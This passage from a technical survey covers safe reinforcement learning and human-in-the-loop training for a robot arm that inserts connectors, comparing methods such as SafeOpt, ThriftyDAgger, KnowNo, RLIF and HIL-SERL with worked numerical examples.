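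That budget allowed minor contact with the tyres and penalised only the energy of the collisions. This is reasonable for a toy car, but a limit on average collision energy would not be acceptable if the robot could hit a worker's hand. The paper also states that the guarantees proved for Gaussian processes do not extend to its neural-network version, so the hardware results are experimental evidence only.

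### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Prior knowledge | Harm during learning | Size of problem | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | A safe setting and a limit on how fast safety changes | Unlikely at each trial if the assumptions hold | A few settings | Quadrotor: two gains, 30 experiments, no violations |
| Recovery RL | Examples of failure | Reduced, with no guarantee | Camera images | Surgical robot: three runs, about three times the success-to-collision ratio of the next best method |
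| Lagrangian training | None required | Can exceed the budget until the penalty is high enough | Camera images | Did worse than Recovery RL on the surgical robot |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a bound on model error | Average cost within budget if the assumptions hold | Humanoid and camera images in simulation | Race car: five runs, within budget, about twice the starting reward |
| SBSRL | A policy that is safe under all plausible models | Average cost within budget if the assumptions hold | 45 dimensions | Race car: three runs of 75 episodes, within budget |

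The hardware results are not directly comparable because the robots, tasks and definitions of harm differ. None of the tests involved a connector or a person within the robot's reach. The two race car studies share several researchers and a similar set-up, so they are not fully independent evidence.

For the connector arm, SafeOpt works well for tuning approach speed and pushing force. If a larger policy has to learn the insertion itself, SOOPER's approach fits best, since the arm already has a policy that can act as the fallback. But that policy fails in 40% of attempts, so it may not be a safe fallback, and the engineer first has to measure how much harm those failures cause. If the engineer has recordings of cracked boards, a safety critic can provide an extra warning. Lagrangian training alone is suitable only where failure early in training does little damage, such as in simulation or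 on scrap boards.

### Whether anyone can check the assumptions

Critics object that these guarantees depend on quantities that nobody can verify, and the objection is strongest for the Lipschitz constant. A finite number of tests can show that a proposed constant is too small but cannot prove that it is large enough, because safety might drop sharply between two tested settings. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) concedes that an accurate constant may be difficult to compute in real applications.

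*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) argues that the constant is known in many cases. Engineers can sometimes calculate it from physics. With a moving arm mass of 4 kg and a board stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, the peak impact force rises by about 45 newtons for each extra 10 cm per second. That increase is 1.1 times the force limit, so the engineer's bound of 1.5 is cautious. But if the next batch of boards is twice as stiff, the rate becomes 1.6 and the bound is too low. A speed of 8 cm per second, which was safe on the old boards, would produce about 51 newtons on the new ones and exceed the limit.

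Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the constant, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune, and used the Gaussian process alone to decide which settings are safe. The assumption remains, because the Gaussian process relies on a kernel, a formula that specifies how similar the results of neighbouring settings should be. They accept that a perfect kernel may be hard to find, but argue that an engineer can usually choose a conservative one, which assumes large variations over short distances. With such a kernel, the robot needs more experiments. For the quadrotor, they assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly change performance.

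Wendl and colleagues defend their assumptions partly with experiments. They added uniformly distributed disturbances to the robot's commands, up to an eighth of the full range in either direction, which broke the Gaussian assumption. SOOPER remained safe in all five simulated tasks. They conclude that it can tolerate such disturbances if the prior policy is conservative enough. This is useful evidence about random noise, but not about a hazard missing from both the simulator and the data, such as the latch.

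These replies are a persuasive defence of making assumptions, since there is no guarantee without them, but they do not justify treating the guarantee as a measured failure rate. An engineer can at least compare each prediction with what happens next. If the real force exceeds the pessimistic estimate more often than the stated probability allows, the model is wrong and exploration should stop. The fixed force and speed limits should stay in place even while the predictions look accurate.

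### When caution stops the learning

Conservative assumptions reduce the risk of harm, but they can also prevent the robot from learning the task. Suppose the engineer, unsure about the boards, raises the Lipschitz constant from 1.5 to 15. The margin of 0.3 now permits a step of only 0.2 cm per second. If the program considers speeds in steps of 0.5 cm per second, no new speed qualifies, and the arm stays at 6 cm per second however many attempts it makes. *Transductive Active Learning* warns that the worst-case constant is typically so large that it prevents expansion.

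A badly placed safety threshold has the same effect. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set their threshold at the starting controller's performance, because SafeOpt could not then have classified any neighbouring setting as safe. The starting policy needs some margin below the limit, and SBSRL's proof explicitly requires it.

The robot can also stop exploring too early, even when its safety rules would allow more exploration. A policy that only pursues reward gives the robot no reason to visit places that look unrewarding, even if data from there would show that a better route is safe. When Wendl and colleagues reduced the exploration bonus in a simulated balancing task, the safe region did not expand and the robot earned less reward. Too large a bonus also hurt performance, because the robot spent its early episodes exploring instead of doing the task.

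Even the right bonus won't lead a robot to every good technique. A slow, straight push and a quick wiggle might both be safe for the connector, while every motion in between jams the plug. SBSRL's guarantee covers only policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones, so an arm that starts with the straight push might never discover the wiggle. A demonstration of the wiggle would give it a second safe starting point.

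The training log can show whether caution is the problem. In SOOPER's simulated tasks, the robot relied on the prior policy less as training went on. If the connector arm keeps switching to its fallback at the same rate and its success rate stays at 60%, the engineer should check where the switches happen. If they cluster at first contact with the board, the model is probably too uncertain there, and a few dozen slow insertions on scrap boards may provide the missing data.

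## Deciding what to ask of people, and when

A person can show the arm in seconds what it might take hours to learn alone, such as the slight tilt that gets a plug past the edge of its socket. But that person usually has other work to do, so the engineer has to decide which kinds of help justify an interruption and whether the person or the robot chooses when help is given.

### What each form of feedback tells the learner

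A 30-second demonstration gives the connector arm an action for each of 300 states. A success label gives it only one yes or no for 300 decisions, so the critic has to infer which of them mattered. But the label takes far less effort from the person, and it applies to the robot's own behaviour, including mistakes that no demonstrator would make.

The table compares seven forms of feedback. The time for a preference comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where people took 3 to 5 seconds on average to choose between two short video clips. The other times are illustrative.

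| Feedback | What the learner receives | Person's time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An action for every state along one path | 30 s, plus a reset | Includes the person's habits and few recoveries |
| Takeover | Actions from a state where the policy was struggling | 20 s | Starts late, or takes a roundabout route |
| Rating | How good the recent behaviour was | 1 s | Unclear which action the person meant |
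| Preference | Which of two clips is better, but not by how much | 3–5 s | Careless choices, especially between similar clips |
| Success label | Whether the whole attempt worked | 2 s | A plug that looks seated but isn't |
| Spoken correction | A direction or a goal, such as "further left" | 3 s | Unclear how far, or which object |
| Emergency stop | A sign that something looked dangerous | 1 s | Too late, or a false alarm |

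Some of these times exclude most of the person's work, because someone must already be watching to rate an action or press the stop button at the right moment. If the robot records its attempts, a person can instead give success labels and preferences at the end of the shift.

For the connector arm, demonstrations are a sensible start because the worker can already do the task. Takeovers then show the arm how to recover from its own mistakes. Every attempt also needs a success label, from a person or a program. Preferences can capture qualities that a success label misses, such as how gently the plug goes in. Christiano and colleagues recommend preferences for behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate.

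### TAMER and delayed ratings

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, which stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the agent and rates its behaviour as it acts. A model $\hat H(s,a)$ learns to predict the rating for each action in each state, and the agent chooses the action with the highest prediction:

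$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$$

The agent does not add up future ratings. The TAMER project page at UT Austin describes this as using a discount factor of 0. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that this can work because people consider an action's long-term effects when they rate it. If the arm tilts the plug in a way that will jam it two seconds later, an experienced worker can rate the tilt as bad immediately.

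By the time a person rates an action, even quickly, the arm has made several more decisions. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over recent actions, weighted by how likely it is that the person meant each one. The original delay model drew on research into how long people take to respond in visual search tasks, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, extended the method to learn from images with a deep neural network. They train the network to minimise

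$$w\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2,\qquad w=\int_{t^f-t^e}^{t^f-t^s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt$$

where $h$ is the rating, $t^f$ is the time it arrives, and $t^s$ and $t^e$ are the start and end of the action. The weight $w$ is the probability that the person meant that action. Warnell and colleagues assume that all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely.

Each of the connector arm's decisions lasts 0.1 seconds, so one rating would apply to 38 decisions, each with a weight of about 0.026. If a bad push took up only three of those decisions, most of the blame would fall on harmless movements. More ratings correct this, because the harmless movements also occur before good ratings and the bad push rarely does.

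With 15 minutes of human feedback, Deep TAMER trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling better than people, often including its own trainers. But mistakes matter much less in a video game, where a poor action only loses points, than on a circuit board.

A trainer's ratings can also change as the robot improves. A trainer may praise the arm for touching the socket in the first hour but expect a full insertion by the third. Gu and colleagues cite experiments showing that a robot's current policy influences people's feedback. This finding conflicts with TAMER's assumption of one fixed rating function.

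### Learning from preferences

With preferences, people don't have to keep to a consistent scale. In the system built by Christiano and colleagues, a person sees two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A reward model $\hat r$ learns to predict these choices. For clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, it uses

$$\hat P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

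where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. This is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, which estimates scores from pairwise choices. If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for one clip and 2 for the other, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the policy then learns from $\hat r$ by ordinary reinforcement learning.

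People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 0.95, so a careless answer has less influence on the reward model.

The experiments with real people each needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of feedback. In eight simulated robotics tasks, a person made 700 comparisons, which would take about 47 minutes at 4 seconds each. The system tried to choose informative pairs to compare by selecting those on which several reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse.

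The method saves human time but uses a lot of robot time. Warnell and colleagues say it needs around 10 million steps in a simulator. The connector arm would have to run continuously for more than 11 days to make that many decisions.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of the standard reward model in its field. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, replaces the formula with a network that takes both videos as input and predicts which one is preferred. In a test on unfamiliar data, this raised its score for ranking attempts from 0.325 to 0.655. This result supports evaluating both attempts together, at least for a large model trained on video.

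### Who decides when a person helps

In a human-gated scheme, a person watches the robot and takes over when they think it needs help. In a robot-gated scheme, the robot asks for help and the person can do something else in the meantime. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe the burden of takeovers as

$$B=C\,(L+I)$$

where $C$ is the expected number of takeovers per attempt, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the length of the correction. Suppose the connector arm needs help in one attempt out of ten, switching takes 5 seconds and the correction takes 15. The burden is then $0.1\times(5+15)=2$ seconds per attempt.

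The formula leaves out the time a person spends watching before taking over. In a human-gated scheme, the person must watch the whole 30-second attempt, which takes far longer than helping.

A robot-gated scheme avoids this burden but depends on the robot to detect trouble. The robot must also be able to wait safely for an answer, which the connector arm can't do while it is pressing on the board.

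### ThriftyDAgger: thresholds from a help budget

With ThriftyDAgger, a robot requests help when its situation is unfamiliar or when it will probably fail. To measure how unfamiliar a situation is, the method trains several policies on different samples of the human data and compares their proposed actions. If the actions differ greatly, the data offer little guidance for that state.

Novelty alone misses places where the robot often fails despite having plenty of examples, such as the mouth of a tight socket. ThriftyDAgger therefore also trains a critic $\hat Q_{\mathcal G}$, which estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal, and defines risk as

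$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q_{\mathcal G}(s,a)$$

The supervisor chooses a help budget $\alpha_h$, the share of decisions at which they are willing to receive a request. The algorithm then sets each of the two thresholds at the $(1-\alpha_h)$ quantile of the values recorded so far. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 recorded decisions, the risk threshold is the value that only 100 decisions exceeded.

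The robot regains control when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This condition is stricter than the one for handing control to the person, so control does not switch back and forth around a single threshold.

Hoque and colleagues used a 1% budget in simulation and measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk. For the connector arm, a 1% budget would mean about three requests per attempt from each test. To ask in only one attempt out of ten, the arm would need a combined rate of 1 in 3,000 decisions, or 1 in 6,000 for each test. The engineer would need about 200 recorded attempts for ten decisions to exceed each threshold. With fewer attempts, the estimate of such a small quantile would be very uncertain.

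In the simulated task, a robot picked up a ring and threaded it over a cylinder. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, a method in which a person decides when to take over. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49.

The improvement required more human control during training. ThriftyDAgger used about 44 human actions per successful episode and HG-DAgger about 20, although ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers (0.88 compared with 1.49). On those averages, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch adds more work than about 38 time steps of control. This comparison leaves out the continuous watching that HG-DAgger requires, which matters a lot if the supervisor has anything else to do.

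The team also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a memory card game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play. ThriftyDAgger averaged 9.2 successes, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and participants using it found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21. They also reported less frustration and mental load than with HG-DAgger.

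On a physical surgical robot, the method succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts at routing a cable, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger, a difference too small to be conclusive. Copying demonstrations alone never succeeded.

ThriftyDAgger defines risk as the chance of failing the task, so a low-risk action can still be harmful. An arm that will seat the plug by pushing past a worker's fingers can have a high predicted chance of success, in which case the risk estimate won't trigger a request for help. The threshold is also relative, so a state in the riskiest 1% might have a 90% chance of failure under one policy and 5% under another.

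### KnowNo: a calibrated threshold

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets a threshold that corresponds to a stated success rate. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a language model. The model lists possible next steps and gives each a confidence score. If an instruction mentions "the bowl" and there are two, the model may give similar scores to the plastic bowl and the metal one.

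The raw scores may be too high or too low, so KnowNo calibrates them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each example, it records how much confidence the model failed to give the correct answer:

$$\kappa_i = 1-\hat f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the situation, $y_i$ is the correct step and $\hat f$ is the confidence. With $N$ examples and a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$ when the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise, it asks.

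Suppose the connector arm has to choose between four sockets and is allowed to choose wrongly in 15% of cases. With 400 examples, $\hat q$ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the arm keeps any socket with a confidence of at least 0.3. Confidences of 0.55, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04 leave two sockets, so the arm asks which one the worker means. If the first confidence were 0.90, only that socket would remain, and the arm would go ahead without asking.

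The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. With a poor model, more options stay in the set, so the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with a model that favoured certain answer letters. The robot still met the 85% target for correct plans, but it requested help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when using their main model.

On a real arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to its target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. But the robot asked for help in 92% of trials, so calibration made its success rate predictable while leaving it dependent on people. KnowNo still needed somewhat less help than a rival method with the same planning accuracy, which asked in every trial.

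The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. If the arm asks in 67% of attempts and the worker answers 5% of the questions wrongly, success could fall by more than three percentage points. The guarantee covers only the choice of socket, so the arm can still jam the plug in the right one.

Calibration also assumes that new situations resemble the examples. A new policy or a new range of connectors can break this assumption, and the engineer then needs fresh examples. Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step plans and 4 hours for multi-step plans. This much labelling is reasonable after a monthly release but impractical after every online update.

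### What people do when they take over

Algorithms that learn from takeovers make assumptions about why people step in and how well they correct the robot. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions with eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of them.

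To judge the decisions, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its critic as a measure of progress. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions should have looked worse just before a takeover than at other times. They looked almost the same. What changed was the progress over the preceding steps,

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})$$

where $V^*$ is the reference policy's value function and $k$ is the number of steps. People tended to take over when this had levelled off or become negative, so they were reacting to a robot that was stuck.

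A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on bad actions, but still predicted them poorly. It identified 61% of the steps where people intervened, and only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions. Its advantage may come partly from the protocol, because participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. People with different instructions might behave differently.

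The human corrections were often inefficient. The expected time to reach the goal after a person's action averaged 3.16 times the expected time after the best action for takeovers, and 1.91 times for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than before.

These measurements depend on how accurate the reference critic is, and participants had only two camera views and a simplified controller. A worker beside a real arm could see more and might correct it better. Even so, the human action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The corrections contained useful information, but some participants' corrections were only slightly better than chance.

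The learned policy also tended to choose different actions from those people had used. Both kinds of action could succeed, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use corrections to guide exploration without requiring the policy to copy them.

The timing of takeovers is a bigger safety concern than their quality. An arm moving quickly towards the socket seems to be making good progress, even when a hand is about to enter its path. A supervisor who waits for the robot to get stuck will miss that danger.

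### Replacing routine help with programmed help

Many takeovers repeat the same few corrections, such as reopening the gripper after it closes on nothing. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses two programmed controllers to make these routine corrections. One, called CodePolicy, follows a task plan built from simple movements and gripper commands, using camera estimates of where the objects are. The other steers the arm back to a point on the path of a successful demonstration.

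A separate network, the scheduler, chooses between these controllers and the policy that is learning the task. It receives the task reward minus a penalty for using either form of help, so it learns to use them only when they improve the result. The scheduler also has to let the learning policy act alone from time to time. Otherwise, it could keep choosing the reliable programmed routine and never detect that the policy had improved.

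The researchers tested the system on one real arm with five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The final policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts on average, with 60 attempts per task. The takeover rate during training was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on an operator. Training for the USB task took 29 minutes with a takeover rate of 0.96%, or about 17 seconds of human control.

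The robot still needed a lot of help. People or programmed controllers controlled it for 56% of training steps on average, and almost all of that help came from the programs. On the ring-transfer task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

Lin and colleagues tested CodePolicy's contribution on two tasks. On both, the final policy never succeeded when it had neither CodePolicy nor human help. Removing the return to the demonstrated path reduced success to 50% on one task and 47% on the other. An engineer therefore has to prepare a usable routine for each new task, and the 0.77% does not include that work.

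It doesn't include supervision either. A person could override the robot at any time, and most takeovers happened early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Someone therefore had to be ready to take over, even though they controlled the arm less than 1% of the time.

### How many robots one person can help

Suppose that 10% of the connector arm's attempts need 20 seconds of help and that attempts run back to back. Each 30-second attempt then needs an average of 2 seconds of help, so one robot uses 6.7% of a helper's time. Ten robots would use 67%, which seems to leave plenty of spare time.

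Requests don't arrive at convenient intervals, however. If each of ten independent robots needs help 6.7% of the time, the chance that exactly $k$ need it at once is

$$\binom{10}{k}(0.067)^k(0.933)^{10-k}$$

There is a 50% chance that no robot needs help and a 36% chance that exactly one does. Two or more therefore need help at the same time about 14% of the time, and at least one has to wait. With two helpers, a robot has to wait only when three or more need help, which happens about 2.5% of the time. (The calculation is slightly optimistic because a waiting robot still needs help when the next request arrives.)

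The assumption that robots fail independently matters more. If a new batch of connectors has tighter sockets, all ten robots may start to fail within minutes of each other. The helper will then be busiest just when the robots most need new data.

When requests overlap, someone has to choose which robot gets help first. Fleet-DAgger, a family of algorithms, gives each robot a priority and assigns the available human supervisors to the robots with the highest. For the connector arms, a robot that can't wait safely should come first. Among the rest, the engineer might favour one with an unfamiliar failure, since correcting the same jam a tenth time does little to improve the policy.

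### When a person has to watch for harm

The staffing calculation works only if robots can wait for help. A helper who must also stop an arm from hitting someone has to watch that arm all the time. Ten arms then need ten people, even if each person acts for only a few seconds an hour.

*Trial without Error* (2017), by Saunders and colleagues, tackled this labour problem. A person blocks dangerous actions during training, and a supervised learning model learns to imitate those decisions so it can eventually take over. Gu and colleagues consider the amount of human labour involved too great for complex real-world tasks.

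If one in 10,000 of the connector arm's decisions is dangerous, a supervisor sees about 30 examples per shift that the model can learn from. If the policy improves until only one decision in a million is dangerous, the supervisor needs more than three shifts to see one new example. Each example therefore takes more labour to collect as the robot becomes safer.

Showing that the model can replace the person takes even longer. To confirm with 95% confidence the earlier target of about one harmful decision in 30 million, the engineer would have to observe about 90 million decisions without a harmful one. At 10 decisions a second, that takes 2,500 hours, and any update to the policy could make the result out of date.

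A safety filter can protect the worker's hands better than the helper can, because it can check every action without getting tired. The helper can then concentrate on failures that waste time or damage a cheap part, and several robots can share one helper for this work.

### Tired, late and overtrusting supervisors

Even a careful supervisor reacts late. If they take half a second to press the emergency stop, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 cm before it brakes and another 5 cm before it stops. To prevent a collision, they would have to start reacting while the arm was still 30 cm away, when nothing had yet gone wrong.

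Long sessions also affect the quality of feedback. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* notes that people may tire of giving feedback and that their evaluations are often imperfect. In a user study by Hoque and colleagues, participants rated SafeDAgger as more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger asked for help 22 times in a short session, compared with 8 for ThriftyDAgger, and the researchers suspect that frequent interruptions caused some of the frustration.

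Asking less often reduces interruptions but can encourage overtrust. A supervisor sees a problem about every 17 minutes if one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, whereas they may watch for 28 hours without seeing one if the rate is one in a million. Such a record reasonably makes them trust the arm more, but it also makes it easier to look away at the wrong moment.

Overtrust can also spoil the training data. If the program treats every attempt without a takeover as acceptable, it will learn from mistakes the supervisor missed as if they were acceptable behavior. Someone who expects the arm to succeed may also label a half-seated plug as a success. Gu and colleagues warn that safe learning methods often ignore the possibility that people give wrong safety signals.

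The engineer can measure some of these errors. They can show a rater the same pairs of clips twice, hours apart, and count how often the rater's choice changes. They can test the finished connections electrically to find how many success labels were wrong. They can also stage harmless faults and record how long supervisors take to respond. If response times rise after the first hour, the engineer should shorten the sessions before collecting more data.

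## Updating the policy from corrections and from the robot's own trials

At the end of a shift, the connector arm has a log of its attempts, each labeled as a success or failure, and of the corrections people made. How the training program should use this log depends on what it means when a person takes over.

Suppose the plug catches on the rim of the socket at decision 100 and the arm keeps pushing. At decision 130 the worker takes over, backs the plug off, tilts it and slides it in, which takes 50 decisions. (The figures for the connector arm in this section are illustrative.) The policy update depends on whether the learning algorithm treats those 50 actions as an example to copy, the moment of the takeover as a sign that the arm had gone wrong, or the whole attempt as ordinary experience, some of it clumsy.

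### Copying the correction

DAgger assumes that the person is an expert whose actions are right. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robot runs its current policy and the expert then gives the action they would have taken in every state it reached. The program adds these state-action pairs to the earlier ones, retrains the policy on all of them and repeats the process.

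The motivation is a bound on how errors grow. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, summarise it in terms of regret, the performance a policy loses compared with the expert. If the policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ decisions, the regret grows as

$$O(\varepsilon T^2)\ \text{for copying demonstrations},\qquad O(\varepsilon T)\ \text{for DAgger}$$

If the connector arm only copies demonstrations and never recovers from a slip, its error rate of 0.0017 per decision spoils about 77 decisions per attempt on average. DAgger also trains the arm on the states that follow a slip, so it can learn to recover. If recovery takes 20 decisions, the arm's average of 0.5 slips per attempt spoils about 10 decisions.

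However, $\varepsilon$ for plain copying describes mistakes in the states that demonstrators visit, while for DAgger it describes mistakes in the states that the policy itself visits, which are more varied and harder to learn. The bound also compares the policy only with the expert, so a policy that satisfies it can still perform badly if the expert is poor.

DAgger requires a lot of human labeling. One attempt by the connector arm would need 300 labels, which at three seconds each is 15 minutes of work for 30 seconds of motion. Spencer and colleagues add that people give worse feedback when they cannot control the movement they are judging, because they respond late and then overcorrect.

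HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, lets the person take over instead and trains only on the person's actions. It would store 50 pairs from the jammed attempt and ignore the 129 decisions before them. The arm learns how to get off the rim, but the data doesn't mark the approach that led there as poor.

A policy that learns only by copying also has little chance of surpassing its teacher. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on a real arm. HG-DAgger, which learns only by copying, succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a bell, 26% at pushing a ball and 12% at moving a sandbag. On the same tasks, the best results from methods that used reinforcement learning were 100%, 70% and 68%. The team's own method had the best overall record, but HG-DAgger also did worse than HIL-SERL, an independent system, on all three tasks.

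### Learning from the timing of a takeover

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, also uses the moments when nobody steps in. It assumes that while the person leaves the robot alone, its states and actions are good enough. A takeover means that the state has become bad, and the correction shows a near-optimal way back. The program turns each of these into a constraint on the critic. In outline, with a threshold $B$ for "good enough":

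$$
\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a)&\ge B &&\text{while the person does not step in}\\
Q(s,a)&<B &&\text{just before a takeover}\\
Q(s,a_{\text{human}})&\ge Q(s,a') &&\text{during the correction, for every other action } a'
\end{aligned}
$$

The policy then favours actions that the critic rates highly. In a driving task, EIL learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of control by a human expert (a few hundred samples).

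The method suits driving because most of the task is staying out of trouble. With the connector arm, the second constraint depends on how far back "just before" extends. If the worker is slow to react and the arm pushes against the rim for three seconds, a program that marks only the last second as bad will treat the first two as good enough.

RLIF, the method of Luo, Dong and colleagues, drops the assumption that corrections are good and keeps only the assumption about timing. Its reward is

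$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the person takes over at the next step}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary off-policy algorithm then learns to maximise this reward. In the jammed attempt, decision 129 receives −1. The critic carries this penalty back to earlier decisions, so with a discount of 0.99, decision 100, when the plug first caught, has a value of about −0.75. The worker's slow reaction therefore matters less than it does for EIL. The program also stores the correction, but the policy doesn't have to imitate it.

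The argument for RLIF is that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. Luo, Dong and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver would learn to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting into that situation.

The tests used simulated supervisors whose skill ranged from very poor to excellent. A supervisor usually stepped in when a separate reference critic scored the supervisor's action higher than the robot's by some margin. Results are on a scale where 100 is the expert reference. On a hopping robot, with a supervisor that scored about 15, RLIF reached 108, HG-DAgger 25 and DAgger 20. Much of the benefit came from the timing of the takeovers. On a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, RLIF averaged 78 with takeovers timed this way and 35 with random ones. Copying the initial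 data, with no takeovers, scored 54.

The team's theoretical bound gives the same picture. If $V^*$ is the best achievable value, the shortfall of RLIF's policy is at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, $V^{\text{exp}}$ the value of the supervisor's own actions, $\delta$ the margin before they step in and $\epsilon$ a disagreement rate. DAgger's bound contains only the second gap. RLIF therefore has the advantage when people judge better than they act.

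On a real arm with a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, reaching 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets. It also unfolded a cloth with 95% success. These results show that a robot can learn a task from real takeovers without any success labels, but not that ordinary supervisors time their takeovers as well as the simulated ones did. People mostly react when progress stalls. In a later test with four participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that RLIF failed to learn two simulated tasks within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps they allowed.

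### Treating corrections as imperfect data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, assume less about corrections. Their system, HIL-SERL, treats corrections as experience that happens to contain more successes than the robot's own. The reward comes from a trained classifier, which outputs 1 when the camera images show that the task is complete.

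The system keeps two stores of data, one for 20 to 30 demonstrations and one for what happens during training. Corrections go into both, according to Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*. Every training batch takes half its samples from each store. The critic minimises the same squared error as in the 2021 connector study, and the policy minimises

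$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H$ measures how random the policy's actions are and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness the training rewards. Nothing in this formula requires the policy to copy a person.

The equal split matters because successes are rare at first. The connector arm has 7,500 steps from 25 demonstrations and, after 200 attempts, 60,000 steps of its own. Sampling from a single pool would make demonstrations 11% of each batch. The equal split keeps them at 50%, so the critic continues to train on examples that end in a reward.

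HIL-SERL learned most of its tasks to nearly perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours of training on real robots. The tasks included assembling parts of a computer motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms and flipping an object in a pan. Success rates were on average 101% higher than with imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. These results are the strongest evidence that this kind of training works for assembly, though other teams have had less success. In tests by Mo and colleagues, HIL-SERL succeeded in 98% of attempts with the bell but only 36% with the ball and 16% with the sandbag.

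Zhao and colleagues argue that equal sampling wastes what people do well. They recorded 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot and found that operators made nearly the same movements when picking it up but varied widely where the task needed precision. Their algorithm, SiLRI, therefore keeps the policy close to human behaviour only where people agree:

$$\lVert\pi(s)-\beta(s)\rVert\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\quad\text{for every state } s$$

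Here $\beta(s)$ is the average human action predicted by a network that trains on demonstrations and corrections, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the spread of human actions, and $\kappa$ is a constant. If $\kappa=1$ and people's sideways movements vary by 0.2 mm on the approach and 1.5 mm at the rim, the policy may differ from the human average by up to the same amount in each place.

SiLRI enforces the constraint with a Lagrangian penalty, and a network sets the penalty's weight $\lambda(s)$ for each state. The policy maximises the critic's estimate minus $\lambda(s)$ times its distance from the human action. The weight rises in states where the policy is further from the average human action than the constraint allows, and falls where the policy is well within the limit. In experiments on two types of real robot, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes.

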